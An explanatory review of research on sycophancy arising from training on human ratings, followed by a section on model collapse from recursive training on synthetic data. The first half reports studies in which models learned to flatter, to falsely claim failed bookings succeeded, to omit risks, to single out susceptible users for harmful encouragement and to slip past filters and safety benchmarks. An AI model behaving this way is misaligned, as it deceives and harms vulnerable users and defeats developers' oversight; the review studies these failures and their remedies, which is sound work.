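Ratings can teach flattery only if people rate flattering answers higher. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested whether they do, using 15,000 pairs of responses from Anthropic's preference data. The researchers had GPT-4 label each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and agreement with the user's beliefs, then used the labels to predict which response people preferred. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features. People also tended to prefer truthful responses, and no single feature changed the chance that a response would be preferred by more than about 6 percentage points.

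Bhattacharjee and colleagues also considered whether the user's claim was valid, because agreeing with a user who is right is not sycophancy. They used a language model to grade how much each response in three human preference datasets agreed with the user. The table shows how often people preferred the response that agreed more with the user, minus how often they preferred the one that agreed less, in percentage points.

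| Preference data | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (crowdworkers) | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena (users of a public site) | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment (annotators in five countries) | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

The overall preference for agreement is mild, and much of it is for agreement with valid claims. In all three datasets, the two responses most often agreed with the user equally. The clear exception is Chatbot Arena, where people often preferred agreement with invalid claims about morals and relationships.

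Visitors to Chatbot Arena vote on answers to their own questions, which may be part of the reason. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, conjecture that people reward agreement more when they judge responses to their own prompts, because they share the misconception in the prompt. If they are right, thumbs-up ratings would reward agreement more than ratings from third parties, since they always come from the person who wrote the prompt. The comparison in the table doesn't test the conjecture properly, because the three datasets also differ in their questions, models and instructions to raters.

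People also find it harder to recognise flattery when they don't know the answer. Sharma and colleagues collected 266 common misconceptions and showed crowdworkers two responses to each, one that corrected it with an explanation and one that convincingly agreed. The workers tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. The preference model used to train Claude 2 made similar mistakes, choosing the sycophantic response for 45 per cent of the hardest ones. It rated the sycophantic response above a correction without an explanation 95 per cent of the time. The test was demanding because the researchers had picked each sycophantic response from 4,096 attempts.

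Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, studied how flattery affects people. In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o. Those who talked to a sycophantic version rated its responses 9 per cent higher in quality than the others did, and their stated likelihood of using it again was 13 per cent higher. On a seven-point scale, they were also about one point more convinced that they had been in the right and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They called the model objective or fair about as often as the other group did, so many apparently did not notice the flattery.

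The comparison probably overstates people's taste for flattery. Cheng and colleagues told the sycophantic version to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other version to treat them as the opposite. A participant who had behaved reasonably therefore had good reason to dislike the second version. A second experiment, with 804 people, reduced this problem by using written accounts of conflicts in which Reddit readers had judged the narrator to be in the wrong. Participants showed a similar preference for the flattering response, but neither experiment included a balanced adviser.

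### From a mild preference to a strong habit

A small preference in the ratings can have a large effect once training optimises for it. Suppose that a prompt contains a false belief and the model agrees with it with probability $p$. Shapira and colleagues analyse the ideal result of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of weight $\beta$, which makes each response more or less likely in proportion to $e^{r/\beta}$. The new probability of agreement, $p'$, then satisfies

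$$\frac{p'}{1-p'}=\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{\mathbb{E}\left[e^{r/\beta}\mid\text{agrees}\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[e^{r/\beta}\mid\text{corrects}\right]}$$

With $\beta$ at 0.05, a model that agrees 20 per cent of the time at first will agree 65 per cent of the time after training if agreement always earns 0.1 more reward than correction. The odds of agreement rise by a factor of $e^2$, or 7.4. If correction earns 0.1 more instead, agreement falls to 3 per cent.

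To see how often each case occurs, Shapira and colleagues sampled 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. Public reward models gave agreement the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the prompts. Choosing the highest-scoring of several responses made sycophancy more common on these prompts and less common on the others, as the theory predicts.

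An average over all prompts can hide this split. If agreement rises from 20 to 65 per cent on 35 per cent of the prompts and falls to 3 per cent on the rest, the overall rate only rises to about 25 per cent. The split may also help explain why Sharma and colleagues got mixed results with Claude 2's preference model. Reinforcement learning made the model more likely to praise work that the user liked and to repeat the user's mistakes, whereas best-of-$n$ selection from another model's responses made repeated mistakes less likely.

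Sycophancy can arise before a model is trained on approval. Sharma and colleagues found it in their model before reinforcement learning began. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, examined 13 versions of open models at different stages of training and found two separate behaviors. Every base model gave some weight to a claim in the prompt, and more if the claim came from a professor than from an unreliable source. Base models mostly kept their own answer when a user merely objected, but every post-trained version gave in more often than its base model. This was true even of versions that had only supervised fine-tuning and no training on preferences.

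Training on approval may also teach models to make wrong answers more convincing. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported that such training raised people's approval of answers about long texts by 6 to 9 percentage points while barely improving accuracy. In one case, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41 to 65 per cent. But in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the original study's code and found major bugs that made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. When they corrected one of the experiments, the evidence for the original claims disappeared. They don't dispute that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, but the original study is no longer good evidence that standard training has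 this effect.

### Training on simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when user ratings are the reward. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training, and had it talk to users simulated by other language models, which rated each response from 1 to 10. After each round, the researchers labeled the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth thumbs-down, then trained the model on them with KTO.

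The conversations covered four situations, and the model learned a harmful way to please users in each:

- **Therapy.** Users wanted support for something harmful, such as gambling or violence, and the model learned to encourage them. It told a pharmacist who planned to take medicine from work and sell it for gambling money that the plan was clever, and gave advice on avoiding detection.
- **Bookings.** The booking tool always failed, but users could not see the error. The model learned to say that the booking had gone through, or to talk users out of making one.
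- **Advice.** Users were unsure whether to try something risky, such as smoking. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, because users who went ahead had a good experience and gave higher ratings afterwards.
- **Politics.** The model came to agree strongly with users' views, including extreme ones.

These habits appeared within a few rounds of training. Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also became much more harmful.

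Most people would not reward a therapist for encouraging an addiction, so Williams and colleagues then made only some of the therapy users susceptible. A short profile described these users as gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot, and the rest as independent. Even when only 2 per cent were susceptible, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

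A simple calculation shows why being rare does not protect such users. Suppose that a harmful answer gains $a$ points of reward with a susceptible user and loses $b$ points with anyone else. If the model's context implies a probability $q$ that this user is susceptible, the harmful answer pays off on average when

$$q>\frac{b}{a+b}$$

If $a$ and $b$ are equal, harmful answers gain reward only when $q$ exceeds 50 per cent. If 2 per cent of users are susceptible, giving everyone harmful answers would lose reward, but a user's profile can raise $q$ for that person well above 50 per cent.

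In further tests, half the users were susceptible, and the model learned to target them even when their profiles differed from other users' only in favourite colour. When both groups started with identical messages, the model could distinguish them only by how the conversation continued. It gave harmful responses in 75 per cent of conversations with susceptible users and 20 per cent of conversations with other users.

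### Safeguards that failed or hid the problem

Williams and colleagues first tried adding ordinary safety data to every round of training. Even when it made up 75 per cent of the data, it did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations. But it improved the model's scores on standard safety benchmarks, so a developer relying on them would have thought the model safer than it was.

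They also had GPT-4o mini remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but none of the four versions of the filter worked best in every task. In the booking task, the filter stopped the model from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to discourage users from booking, which is harder to detect. In the therapy and political conversations, the filter removed most of the clearly harmful examples, but the model still became harmful by learning from the borderline ones that remained.

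The benchmarks failed to detect much of the problem even without these safeguards. Training on user ratings often did not change scores for sycophancy and toxicity. When only 2 per cent of the therapy users were susceptible, the model scored the same as the original, presumably because the test prompts contained none of the cues that triggered the harmful behaviour. In its written reasoning, the model almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, so the reasoning was not a reliable warning either.

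### How much do simulated users prove?

The experiment shows that a model can find and exploit people who reward harmful answers, but it doesn't measure how many such people exist. The researchers built the weaknesses into the simulated users, and they acknowledge that it is unrealistic for a booking tool to always fail and for risky choices to always turn out well. The language models that played the users may also have rewarded answers that no real person would like.

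Williams and colleagues could also rate every conversation and pick out those with the highest and lowest ratings, whereas real users rate very few responses. A real developer would normally combine ratings with rewards for accuracy and safety, which this experiment did not do. These differences could delay manipulation or prevent it. But commercial models are much more capable than an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and may have more information about each user.

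Testing this on real people would expose vulnerable users to harmful advice, so a close replication is unlikely. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine were hospitalized and three died. These cases show that some users are vulnerable to a model that validates whatever they believe, but they do not show that training on ratings taught ChatGPT to single such people out.

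### The case for user feedback

User feedback is useful despite these risks because it reveals problems that developers would otherwise miss. OpenAI says a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. The GPT-4o update passed the company's formal tests, and ratings and usage figures from the A/B test favoured it, but users made the problem obvious within a weekend, mainly through written complaints. Developers can learn a lot from reading such complaints without using every rating as a reward.

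Ignoring ratings would also leave developers to decide how warm a chatbot should be. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the less validating GPT-5 in August 2025, some users found the new model cold and felt they had lost a friend. Many were presumably adults who enjoyed a friendlier style, and a chatbot can be warm without agreeing with false claims.

Replacing users with an AI judge doesn't remove the problem either. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The instructions for social harmony rewarded responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers then trained a small Llama model with 20 of these sets of instructions, and with 20 that favoured the opposite values. Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9 per cent with the first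 group and 36.9 per cent with the second. The difference was small but grew throughout training, and the researchers had deliberately picked values likely to cause trouble.

### Rewarding long-term satisfaction

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction, because it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its 2025 posts do not define this measure or report results from using it. The choice of measure matters because users who tried the April update were more likely to return each day, so the update would have looked even better if OpenAI had judged it by how often people came back.

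Frequent use can even accompany harm. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a month-long study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which 981 people used ChatGPT daily. Those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Lonely or troubled people may use it more, so this doesn't prove that heavy use caused the harm, but usage is still a poor measure of well-being. It might be better to ask people weeks later whether the advice had worked out, though few would answer, and it would be hard to tell which response had made the difference.

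Longer-term rewards may also give a model more opportunity to manipulate people. If the reward depends on how a user feels after many conversations, the model can raise it as effectively by changing what the user wants as by helping. Williams and colleagues trained models on conversations of up to ten turns and found no significant increase in harm compared with one or two turns. They attribute this result to the weakness of their method, because the training was unstable.

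### Testing for sycophancy before release

OpenAI also said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and block a launch over behaviour problems, even when A/B results look good. This addresses the April failure more directly, because the company would no longer have to weigh a vague impression against a clear number. Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test as early as 2022.

Such tests need to resemble real use. A model that corrects an anonymous user may agree with the same claim when it has a profile of the user. Williams and colleagues used benchmarks that missed behaviour aimed at a few users, and they recommend inspecting responses to the kinds of conversations used in training, which only the developer can do. The tests must also allow for justified agreement, or a developer could get a good score by making the model contradict everyone. Bhattacharjee and colleagues built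 a grader that accounts for whether the claim is valid, and it matched human judgements on about 92 per cent of examples.

### Limiting the influence of ratings

A developer can also give ratings less weight. In Meta's experiment with heart reactions, this removed the repeated goodbyes but kept only about a third of the extra hearts. A lower weight works best if another reward favours honest answers strongly enough to outweigh the ratings. If that reward scores flattery and honesty equally, a lower weight only slows the move towards flattery.

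Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty $\lambda$ from the reward whenever the model agrees with a false belief. They prove that the smallest penalty that prevents training from increasing agreement is

$$\lambda=\beta\log\frac{\mathbb{E}\left[e^{r/\beta}\mid\text{agrees}\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[e^{r/\beta}\mid\text{corrects}\right]}$$

or zero if this is negative. In the earlier example, where agreement always earned 0.1 more, the penalty is exactly 0.1. It leaves the model as sycophantic as it was before this stage of training, but no more so. They have not yet trained a model this way, though they cite earlier work in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy in best-of-$n$ selection. The method depends on knowing which beliefs are false and on detecting agreement reliably, and a model could learn to express agreement in ways that the detector misses.

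Changing the reward model's instructions is simpler. Sharma and colleagues added a request for truthful answers to the conversations that Claude 2's preference model scored, and it then chose less sycophantic responses. When the model picked from 4,096 deliberately sycophantic responses about the hardest misconceptions without that request, its pick still endorsed the misconception about 75 per cent of the time. The figure for an ideal judge that always preferred the truth was about 25 per cent.

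Developers can also change the preference data. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest recruiting more representative raters and rebalancing the data so that it does not favour agreement when users need correction. They have not trained a model on such data, so the benefit is still uncertain.

Commercial pressure can undo any of these remedies. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. The message linked to a list of goals, including raising the number of daily users by 5 per cent before the end of the year.

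## Why does repeated training on model output lose information?

When each model in a series trains only on text from the model before it, no user, verifier or stronger teacher supplies new information, so later models have no reliable way to recover what an earlier one lost. The best-known account of this process, *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024), distinguishes two phases of model collapse. In early collapse, models lose information about the tails of the data, meaning its rare words, facts and styles. In late collapse, their output bears little resemblance to the original data and often varies much less.

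### Three kinds of error

The main cause of collapse is that a finite sample can miss rare items by chance. Shumailov and colleagues call this statistical approximation error, and it would disappear with unlimited data.

Functional expressivity error arises when a model cannot represent the data it trains on. Suppose the data form two separate clusters, but the model can only fit a single bell curve. The best fit has its peak in the gap between the clusters, where there may be no data. Samples from the model then fill the gap, and the next model trains on them as though they were real data. With unlimited data and perfect training, this error would happen only once, because a second bell curve can match the first exactly.

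Functional approximation error comes from the learning procedure. Even if some setting of the parameters would represent the data perfectly, training may not find it, for example because gradient descent tends to reach certain solutions rather than others.

The errors build up because each generation is trained on its predecessor's output, including the mistakes. A more expressive model may reduce these errors by matching the true distribution better, or increase them by fitting the noise more closely.

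The mathematics in the *Nature* paper assumes that each model trains only on the output of the model before it, which researchers call the *replace* regime. The results don't apply to training sets that keep all the earlier data. The paper originally misprinted the assumption so that it excluded the newest model's output. *Author Correction* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2025) fixed the mistake.

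### Rare items go first

*RAG Collapse* (2026) illustrates the sampling error with a die. Suppose someone rolls a fair die ten times, then makes a new die whose faces come up as often as they did in those rolls. If none of the rolls is a 2, the new die can never show a 2, and neither can any die based on its rolls. The chance of rolling no 2 is $(5/6)^{10}$, or 16 per cent. The chance that at least one face is missing is 73 per cent.

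The same calculation works for words. If a word has probability $q$ and the training set consists of $M$ independent samples, the chance that the word is missing is

$$(1-q)^M\approx e^{-qM}$$

A word expected to appear once in a sample of $M$ words, with $q=1/M$, is missing from 37 per cent of such samples. The figure is 5 per cent for a word expected to appear three times, and less than one in 20,000 for a word expected to appear ten times.

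Words that survive the first generation are still at risk, because their frequencies change at random every time. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, worked out how long they last. If a fairly rare word appears $c$ times in the original data, the chance that it still appears after $k$ generations is approximately

$$1-e^{-c\,g_k},\qquad g_1=1,\quad g_{k+1}=1-e^{-g_k}$$

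For large $k$, $g_k$ is close to $2/k$, so the time it takes to forget a word is roughly proportional to its original count.

Overall variety lasts much longer. One way to measure it is the chance $D$ that two words drawn at random are different. Two random draws from the new data pick the very same sample with probability $1/M$, in which case they cannot differ. Otherwise they amount to two independent draws from the old distribution, which differ with probability $D$. The expected diversity after one generation is therefore

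$$\mathbb{E}[D_{k+1}]=\left(1-\frac{1}{M}\right)D_k$$

The table shows what remains when each generation has a million samples.

| | After 1 generation | After 10 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a word with 1 original appearance survives | 63% | 16% | 2% |
| With 10 appearances | Over 99.9% | 82% | 18% |
| With 100 appearances | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 86% |
| Expected share of original diversity | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

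After ten generations, 84 per cent of the words that appeared only once are gone, while $D$ has fallen by 0.001 per cent. Early collapse is therefore hard to notice, because the model would score nearly the same as before on a test that mostly covers common language.

Eventually even common words disappear, until only one word is left. A word that starts with probability $q$ has the same expected probability in every later generation, so its chance of being the last word left is $q$ and its chance of disappearing is $1-q$. A word that makes up 5 per cent of the original text therefore has a 95 per cent chance of disappearing, but with a million samples per generation, its disappearance would typically take hundreds of thousands of generations.

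Suresh and colleagues checked their formulas on n-gram models, which predict words from counts of short word sequences. They started from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and produced a million tokens in each generation. The number of distinct tokens that survived stayed close to the predicted range, even for models that take preceding words into account, a case the theory does not cover. Neural networks differ because they give every token at least a small probability, so a word missing from one training set can come back later.

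### The shrinking bell curve

The *Nature* paper also analyses a continuous example. Draw $M$ numbers from a normal distribution, calculate their mean and variance, and use these to define a new normal distribution. Then draw $M$ numbers from that one, and so on. If the variance formula is the usual unbiased one, which divides by $M-1$, the mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ change as follows:

$$\mu_{k+1}=\mu_k+\frac{\sigma_k}{\sqrt{M}}\,z_k,\qquad \sigma^2_{k+1}=\sigma^2_k\cdot\frac{\chi^2_{M-1}}{M-1}$$

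Here $z_k$ is a standard normal random number, and $\chi^2_{M-1}$ is a random number with an average of $M-1$. The factor multiplying the variance therefore averages 1, so the expected variance stays constant. Yet Shumailov and colleagues prove that the variance itself tends to zero with probability one.

The variance can shrink in a typical run while its average over all runs stays the same, because the changes in each generation multiply. Suppose the variance rises or falls by 50 per cent in each generation, with equal probability. One rise and one fall leave it at $1.5\times0.5=0.75$ of its original value, and five of each leave it at 24 per cent. The average stays the same only because a few runs have many more rises than falls. Ten rises in a row, for example, make the variance 58 times as large.

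The actual factor is usually much closer to 1, but it has the same effect. The average of its logarithm is about $-1/(M-1)$. With $M=100$, the typical variance shrinks by about 1 per cent per generation, and its half-life is

$$99\times\ln 2\approx 69\text{ generations}$$

If the formula divides by $M$ instead, as the maximum-likelihood estimate does, the expected variance also shrinks, and the half-life is only about 34 generations.

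The mean moves randomly, in steps that are typically a tenth of the current standard deviation when $M=100$. These steps shrink with the variance, so the mean eventually settles. In 25 simulated runs by Suresh and colleagues, the standard deviation always went towards zero, but the means ended up at different values. If the variance follows its typical path, the variances of all the steps add up to about $\sigma_0^2$, so the mean ends up roughly one original standard deviation from its starting value. A larger sample does not reduce this distance much, because the steps are smaller but there are more of them before the variance gets close to zero.

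Suresh and colleagues also prove that collapse takes a number of generations proportional to $M$. With 100 samples, a typical run needs about 460 generations for the standard deviation to fall to a tenth of its original value. Their bound guarantees this with 95 per cent probability after about 2,100 generations. Training sets for language models contain millions or billions of tokens, so sampling error alone would take an extremely long time to remove the variety among common patterns. If a language model gets clearly worse within ten generations, other errors are probably causing most of the decline.

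### Nine generations of OPT-125m

Shumailov and colleagues ran their language experiment on OPT-125m, a Meta model with 125 million parameters. They fine-tuned it on WikiText-2, cut into blocks of 64 tokens, then prompted it with each block to predict the next 64 tokens. The result was a synthetic dataset as large as the original. The next model trained on that dataset and produced another, for nine generations in all. The researchers repeated each experiment five times. The prompts always came from the original articles, so some human text influenced every generation.

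They measured the models' perplexity on real test articles. Perplexity is the exponential of the average next-token loss, so a perplexity of 34 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely tokens. OPT-125m started at 115 and reached 34 after fine-tuning on real articles.

In one version of the experiment, the models trained for five passes per generation and kept none of the original data. Shumailov and colleagues give the loss of performance as "from 20 to 28 perplexity points". This must mean that perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points, to between 54 and 62, because the model started at 34 and the graph's scale runs from 35 to 60. In the other version, the models trained for ten passes, and each generation included a random 10 per cent of the original data. Perplexity then stayed roughly between 32 and 42, which they describe as minor degradation.

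Even the worst of these models did far better than OPT-125m had before fine-tuning, so they still learned or retained much of the task when trained on synthetic text. The experiment's design probably helped, because later generations started from the model that had done best on real validation articles.

Over the generations, a growing share of the models' text was highly probable under the original model, which fits the loss of the tails. But later generations also wrote some text that the original model would almost never have produced, so they had added errors of their own. Given a prompt about the builders of medieval church towers, the original model wrote a confused passage about Revival churches, the fifth generation listed languages, and the ninth listed jackrabbits with tails of various colours.

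Because much of the text was repetitive, Shumailov and colleagues also tried penalising repetition. The models used less suitable words to avoid repeating themselves, and perplexity doubled compared with the original experiment. This suggests that repetition is not the only problem, although a strong penalty also distorts the text.

### How much of the damage comes from beam search?

The models in the *Nature* experiment generated text with five-way beam search instead of random sampling. This method keeps the five most probable partial continuations at each step and outputs the most probable one at the end. It discards alternatives immediately, however large the dataset is. Suppose a model gives "north" a probability of 60 per cent and "south" 40 per cent. Random sampling preserves this ratio on average, whereas a search for the most probable text writes "north" every time. According to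 *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019), beam search leads to repetitive text to which models assign far higher probability than to human writing.

In *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025) measured how much the choice matters. They ran a similar experiment on WikiText-2 with GPT-2 and the newer SmolLM2, using prompts and continuations of 256 tokens each. Every generation started from the original pre-trained model and trained for one pass over its data. The table shows perplexity on real test articles.

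| How the model chose its tokens | GPT-2 | SmolLM2 |
|---|---|---|
| Generation 0, any method | 29 | 13 |
| Generation 9, always the most probable token | 83 | 90 |
| Generation 9, beam search | 78 | 89 |
| Generation 9, random sampling | 59 | 15 |
| Generation 9, random sampling at temperature 0.9 | 45 | 24 |
| Generation 9, random choice among the top 50 tokens | 48 | 19 |
| Generation 9, nucleus sampling | 49 | 22 |

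Nucleus sampling chooses at random from the smallest set of tokens that together have, in this case, 95 per cent of the probability.

SmolLM2's perplexity rose by 76 points with beam search but by only about one point with random sampling, so beam search accounts for nearly all of the damage to that model. With GPT-2, random sampling still caused 60 per cent of the rise. GPT-2's sampled text also became very unlike human writing, probably because a weak model gives too much probability to unsuitable words and random sampling selects them accordingly. Perplexity does not measure all of the damage. GPT-2's accuracy at predicting the next token fell by 6.3 percentage points with random sampling and by 3.5 with beam search.

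Drayson and colleagues did not test OPT-125m, so exactly how much of the collapse in the *Nature* experiment was due to beam search is unknown. OPT-125m is closer to GPT-2 than to SmolLM2 in age and ability, which suggests that beam search made its collapse considerably worse but did not cause all of it. Drayson and colleagues left beam search out of their later experiments because they considered the collapse it caused unrealistic, and they note that such methods are rare in open-ended text generation.

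How answers are sampled and how many times the model trains on each one can matter as much. Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026), in *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, trained Qwen3-1.7B on its own answers to 3,000 questions for five rounds. The entropy of its answers fell by 60 per cent over four rounds, mostly because the model trained on each answer twice. The rest of the fall came from nucleus sampling, which always chose a token if it had at least 95 per cent of the probability. This happened at 73 per cent of steps in the original model and 90 per cent after five rounds. In a single run with plain random sampling and one pass over each answer, entropy stayed flat, as expected if the average gradient is zero when answers are not filtered.

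*Break Step* (Liu and Han, 2026) traced a much faster loss of variety to the random number generator. The program vLLM, which many researchers use to generate text, draws a random number for every token in the vocabulary at each step. If a batch of prompts shares one seed, the generator's starting value, all its responses use the same numbers, so vLLM tends to pick the same words at the same positions. Training then makes those words more likely, and if the next round uses the same seed, vLLM picks them even more often.

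When Liu and Han used the same random seed for every prompt and generation, the share of four-word sequences that were unique in StableLM-2-1.6B's output fell from 98 to 15 per cent in three generations. The share was still 95 per cent when they changed the shared seed between generations, and it stayed above 99 per cent when they gave every prompt its own seed. With independent seeds, five of the eight models they tested drifted slowly. The other three became incoherent, although their text remained varied. Shared seeds can't explain the *Nature* result, because that experiment used beam search, which makes no random draws, but they may have exaggerated collapse in other experiments.

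### Fluent text with wrong facts

A model may start to lose facts while it still writes well. In *Knowledge Collapse in LLMs*, Keisha, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained Gemma 3 1B, a Google model with 1 billion parameters, on text mixtures that were 25, 50 or 100 per cent synthetic. In each generation, the model continued passages from WikiText-2 and trained for half a pass over the result. The researchers then tested it on 100 questions from each of five MMLU subjects, such as geography and world religions.

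They describe three stages. At first the model answers reliably. Then its accuracy falls, but it still answers in the right format and with high confidence. In the last stage, it scores close to chance and its text becomes incoherent. With 25 per cent synthetic text, the second stage began only in later generations, while with 100 per cent it began early and led to the third.

One question, which follows a passage about Hernando Cortés, is about Spain's aims in America. Gemma initially gave a probability of 0.999 to the correct answer, that Spain wanted to expand its territory. With 25 per cent synthetic text, it was still right in the fourth generation. In the sixth, it gave a probability of 0.936 to the wrong answer, that the Spanish wanted to escape oppression at home.

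The discrete calculation suggests a reason fluency might last longer. Grammatical patterns occur in almost every sentence, whereas a particular fact may appear only once or twice, so a finite sample is much more likely to omit the fact. A result from Keisha and colleagues is consistent with this. When they used only passages related to world religions, accuracy on that subject fell by 0.05 percentage points per generation, compared with 0.84 when they used general Wikipedia text. However, they selected the passages for their similarity to the test questions.

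The experiment does not show how much of the loss is due to synthetic text, because it has no comparison run on real text alone. Repeated fine-tuning on short Wikipedia passages could make a model forget facts even if people wrote the passages. Some of the numbers also conflict. The paper reports an average accuracy of 72 per cent for short-answer prompts in one experiment, but the graph of that experiment only goes up to 35 per cent.

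Sumit and colleagues' Qwen model lost almost no accuracy, answering 57.3 per cent of 600 multiple-choice questions correctly at the start and 56.7 per cent after five rounds. But it became more confident, and its accuracy on the 20 per cent of questions where it was most confident fell from 86.7 to 80.0 per cent. The model trained on short answers to factual questions instead of long continuations, which may explain why it retained more. In both studies, though, confidence became a worse guide to whether an answer was right.

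### The same loop with images

Image generators can degrade in a similar way, and beam search cannot be the cause there because they do not use it. Alemohammad and colleagues, who called the problem Model Autophagy Disorder (MAD), compared three kinds of training loop, which *Self-Correcting Self-Consuming Loops for Generative Model Training* (2024) summarises. In the first, each generation trained only on synthetic images. The second added a fixed set of real images, and the third added new real images every generation. Only the third avoided degradation. Alemohammad and colleagues concluded that without enough fresh real data, either quality or diversity declines.

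A fixed set of real images can still be useful if the model's own images serve as examples of what to move away from. *Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data* (2024) proposes a method that uses synthetic images this way, and it prevented the degradation completely. The paper notes that earlier remedies could stop the decline, but only after quality had fallen below that of the first generation.

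## Are real language models likely to collapse?

A series of models gets steadily worse when each one trains only on text from the model before it. Developers rarely train models this way, because old web pages stay available after a new model appears. If developers keep the human text and add synthetic text to it, theory and small experiments suggest that the errors stop growing. Synthetic text can still make additional data less useful or crowd out rare information, and part of the disagreement among researchers is over whether to call that collapse.

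### What happens if developers keep the old data?

*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compares the replace regime with the *accumulate* regime, in which each generation trains on the original data and all the synthetic data produced since. Its mathematical example is linear regression, where a model estimates $d$ coefficients from $T$ noisy measurements. Each fitted model then generates $T$ new, equally noisy measurements for later models to train on.

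Let $e_n$ be the error in the coefficients of model $n$, and $\varepsilon_n$ the new error that comes from the noise in batch $n$. In the replace regime, each model inherits its predecessor's error and adds another:

$$e_{n+1}=e_n+\varepsilon_{n+1}$$

In the accumulate regime, the first $n$ batches have an average error of $e_n$, and the newest batch has an error of $e_n+\varepsilon_{n+1}$. The next model averages all $n+1$ batches:

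$$e_{n+1}=\frac{n\,e_n+(e_n+\varepsilon_{n+1})}{n+1}=e_n+\frac{\varepsilon_{n+1}}{n+1}$$

The variances of independent errors add, and dividing an error by $i$ divides its variance by $i^2$. In the replace regime, the expected squared error after $n$ generations is therefore $n$ times that of the first model. In the accumulate regime, it is $1+\frac14+\frac19+\dots+\frac1{n^2}$ times that of the first model, a sum that never exceeds $\pi^2/6$, or about 1.645.

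Accumulation also gives later models more data, which might be the only reason it helps. To test this, Gerstgrasser and colleagues considered a third regime, in which model $n$ trains on $nT$ measurements that all come from the previous model. The error then grows slowly but without limit, as $1+\frac12+\frac13+\dots+\frac1n$.

| Generation | Replace | Replace, with growing datasets | Accumulate |
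|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.93 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.19 | 1.63 |
| Limit | None | None | 1.645 |

Accumulating data limits the error but doesn't remove it, because no term in the equation brings $e_n$ back towards zero. If all ten batches contained real measurements, the error would fall to about 0.1 when $T$ is much larger than $d$. With the accumulated data it is 1.55, about 15 times as large.

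Accumulating data also takes more compute with every generation, since the training set keeps growing. Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues therefore tested a compromise in *Collapse or Thrive?* (2024), in which all the data accumulate but each model trains on a random sample of fixed size. By the tenth generation, only about a tenth of that sample is real. In five settings, including two with language models, the loss was higher than with full accumulation but lower than with replacement, and it typically levelled off.

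A rough extension of the calculation above, for a model that estimates a single average, suggests why. Sampling adds up to one unit of error to each model, but that model's output then makes up only a small part of the growing pool, so the total error approaches about three units instead of growing forever.

Accumulation also stops the bell curve from shrinking. For a normal distribution with variance $\sigma_0^2$ and $M$ new samples per generation, Kazdan and colleagues proved that the expected variance approaches

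$$\sigma_0^2\cdot\frac{\sin(\pi/\sqrt M)}{\pi/\sqrt M}$$

With $M=100$, this is 98.4 per cent of the original variance. The remaining 1.6 per cent equals the expected squared drift of the mean, which is again about $\pi^2/6$ times the first model's error.

### Tests on language models

Gerstgrasser and colleagues tested the prediction using TinyStories as the "real" data. In each generation, they trained a model from new random parameters for one pass and had it write a dataset as large as the original. The table shows the loss on original stories.

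| Model | Generation 1 | Generation 4, accumulate | Generation 4, replace | Generation 10, replace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9 million parameters | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 | 2.91 |
| The same, sampling at temperature 0.3 | 1.82 | 1.75 | 5.82 | 9.85 |
| Llama 2, 12 million | 2.06 | 1.94 | 2.72 | – |
| Llama 2, 42 million | 1.90 | 1.76 | 2.52 | – |
| Llama 2, 126 million | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 | – |

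At temperature 0.3 with replacement, the loss reached 9.85, close to the 10.8 that a model would get by giving all 50,257 tokens in GPT-2's usual vocabulary the same probability. With accumulation, the low temperature made almost no difference, at least up to the fourth generation.

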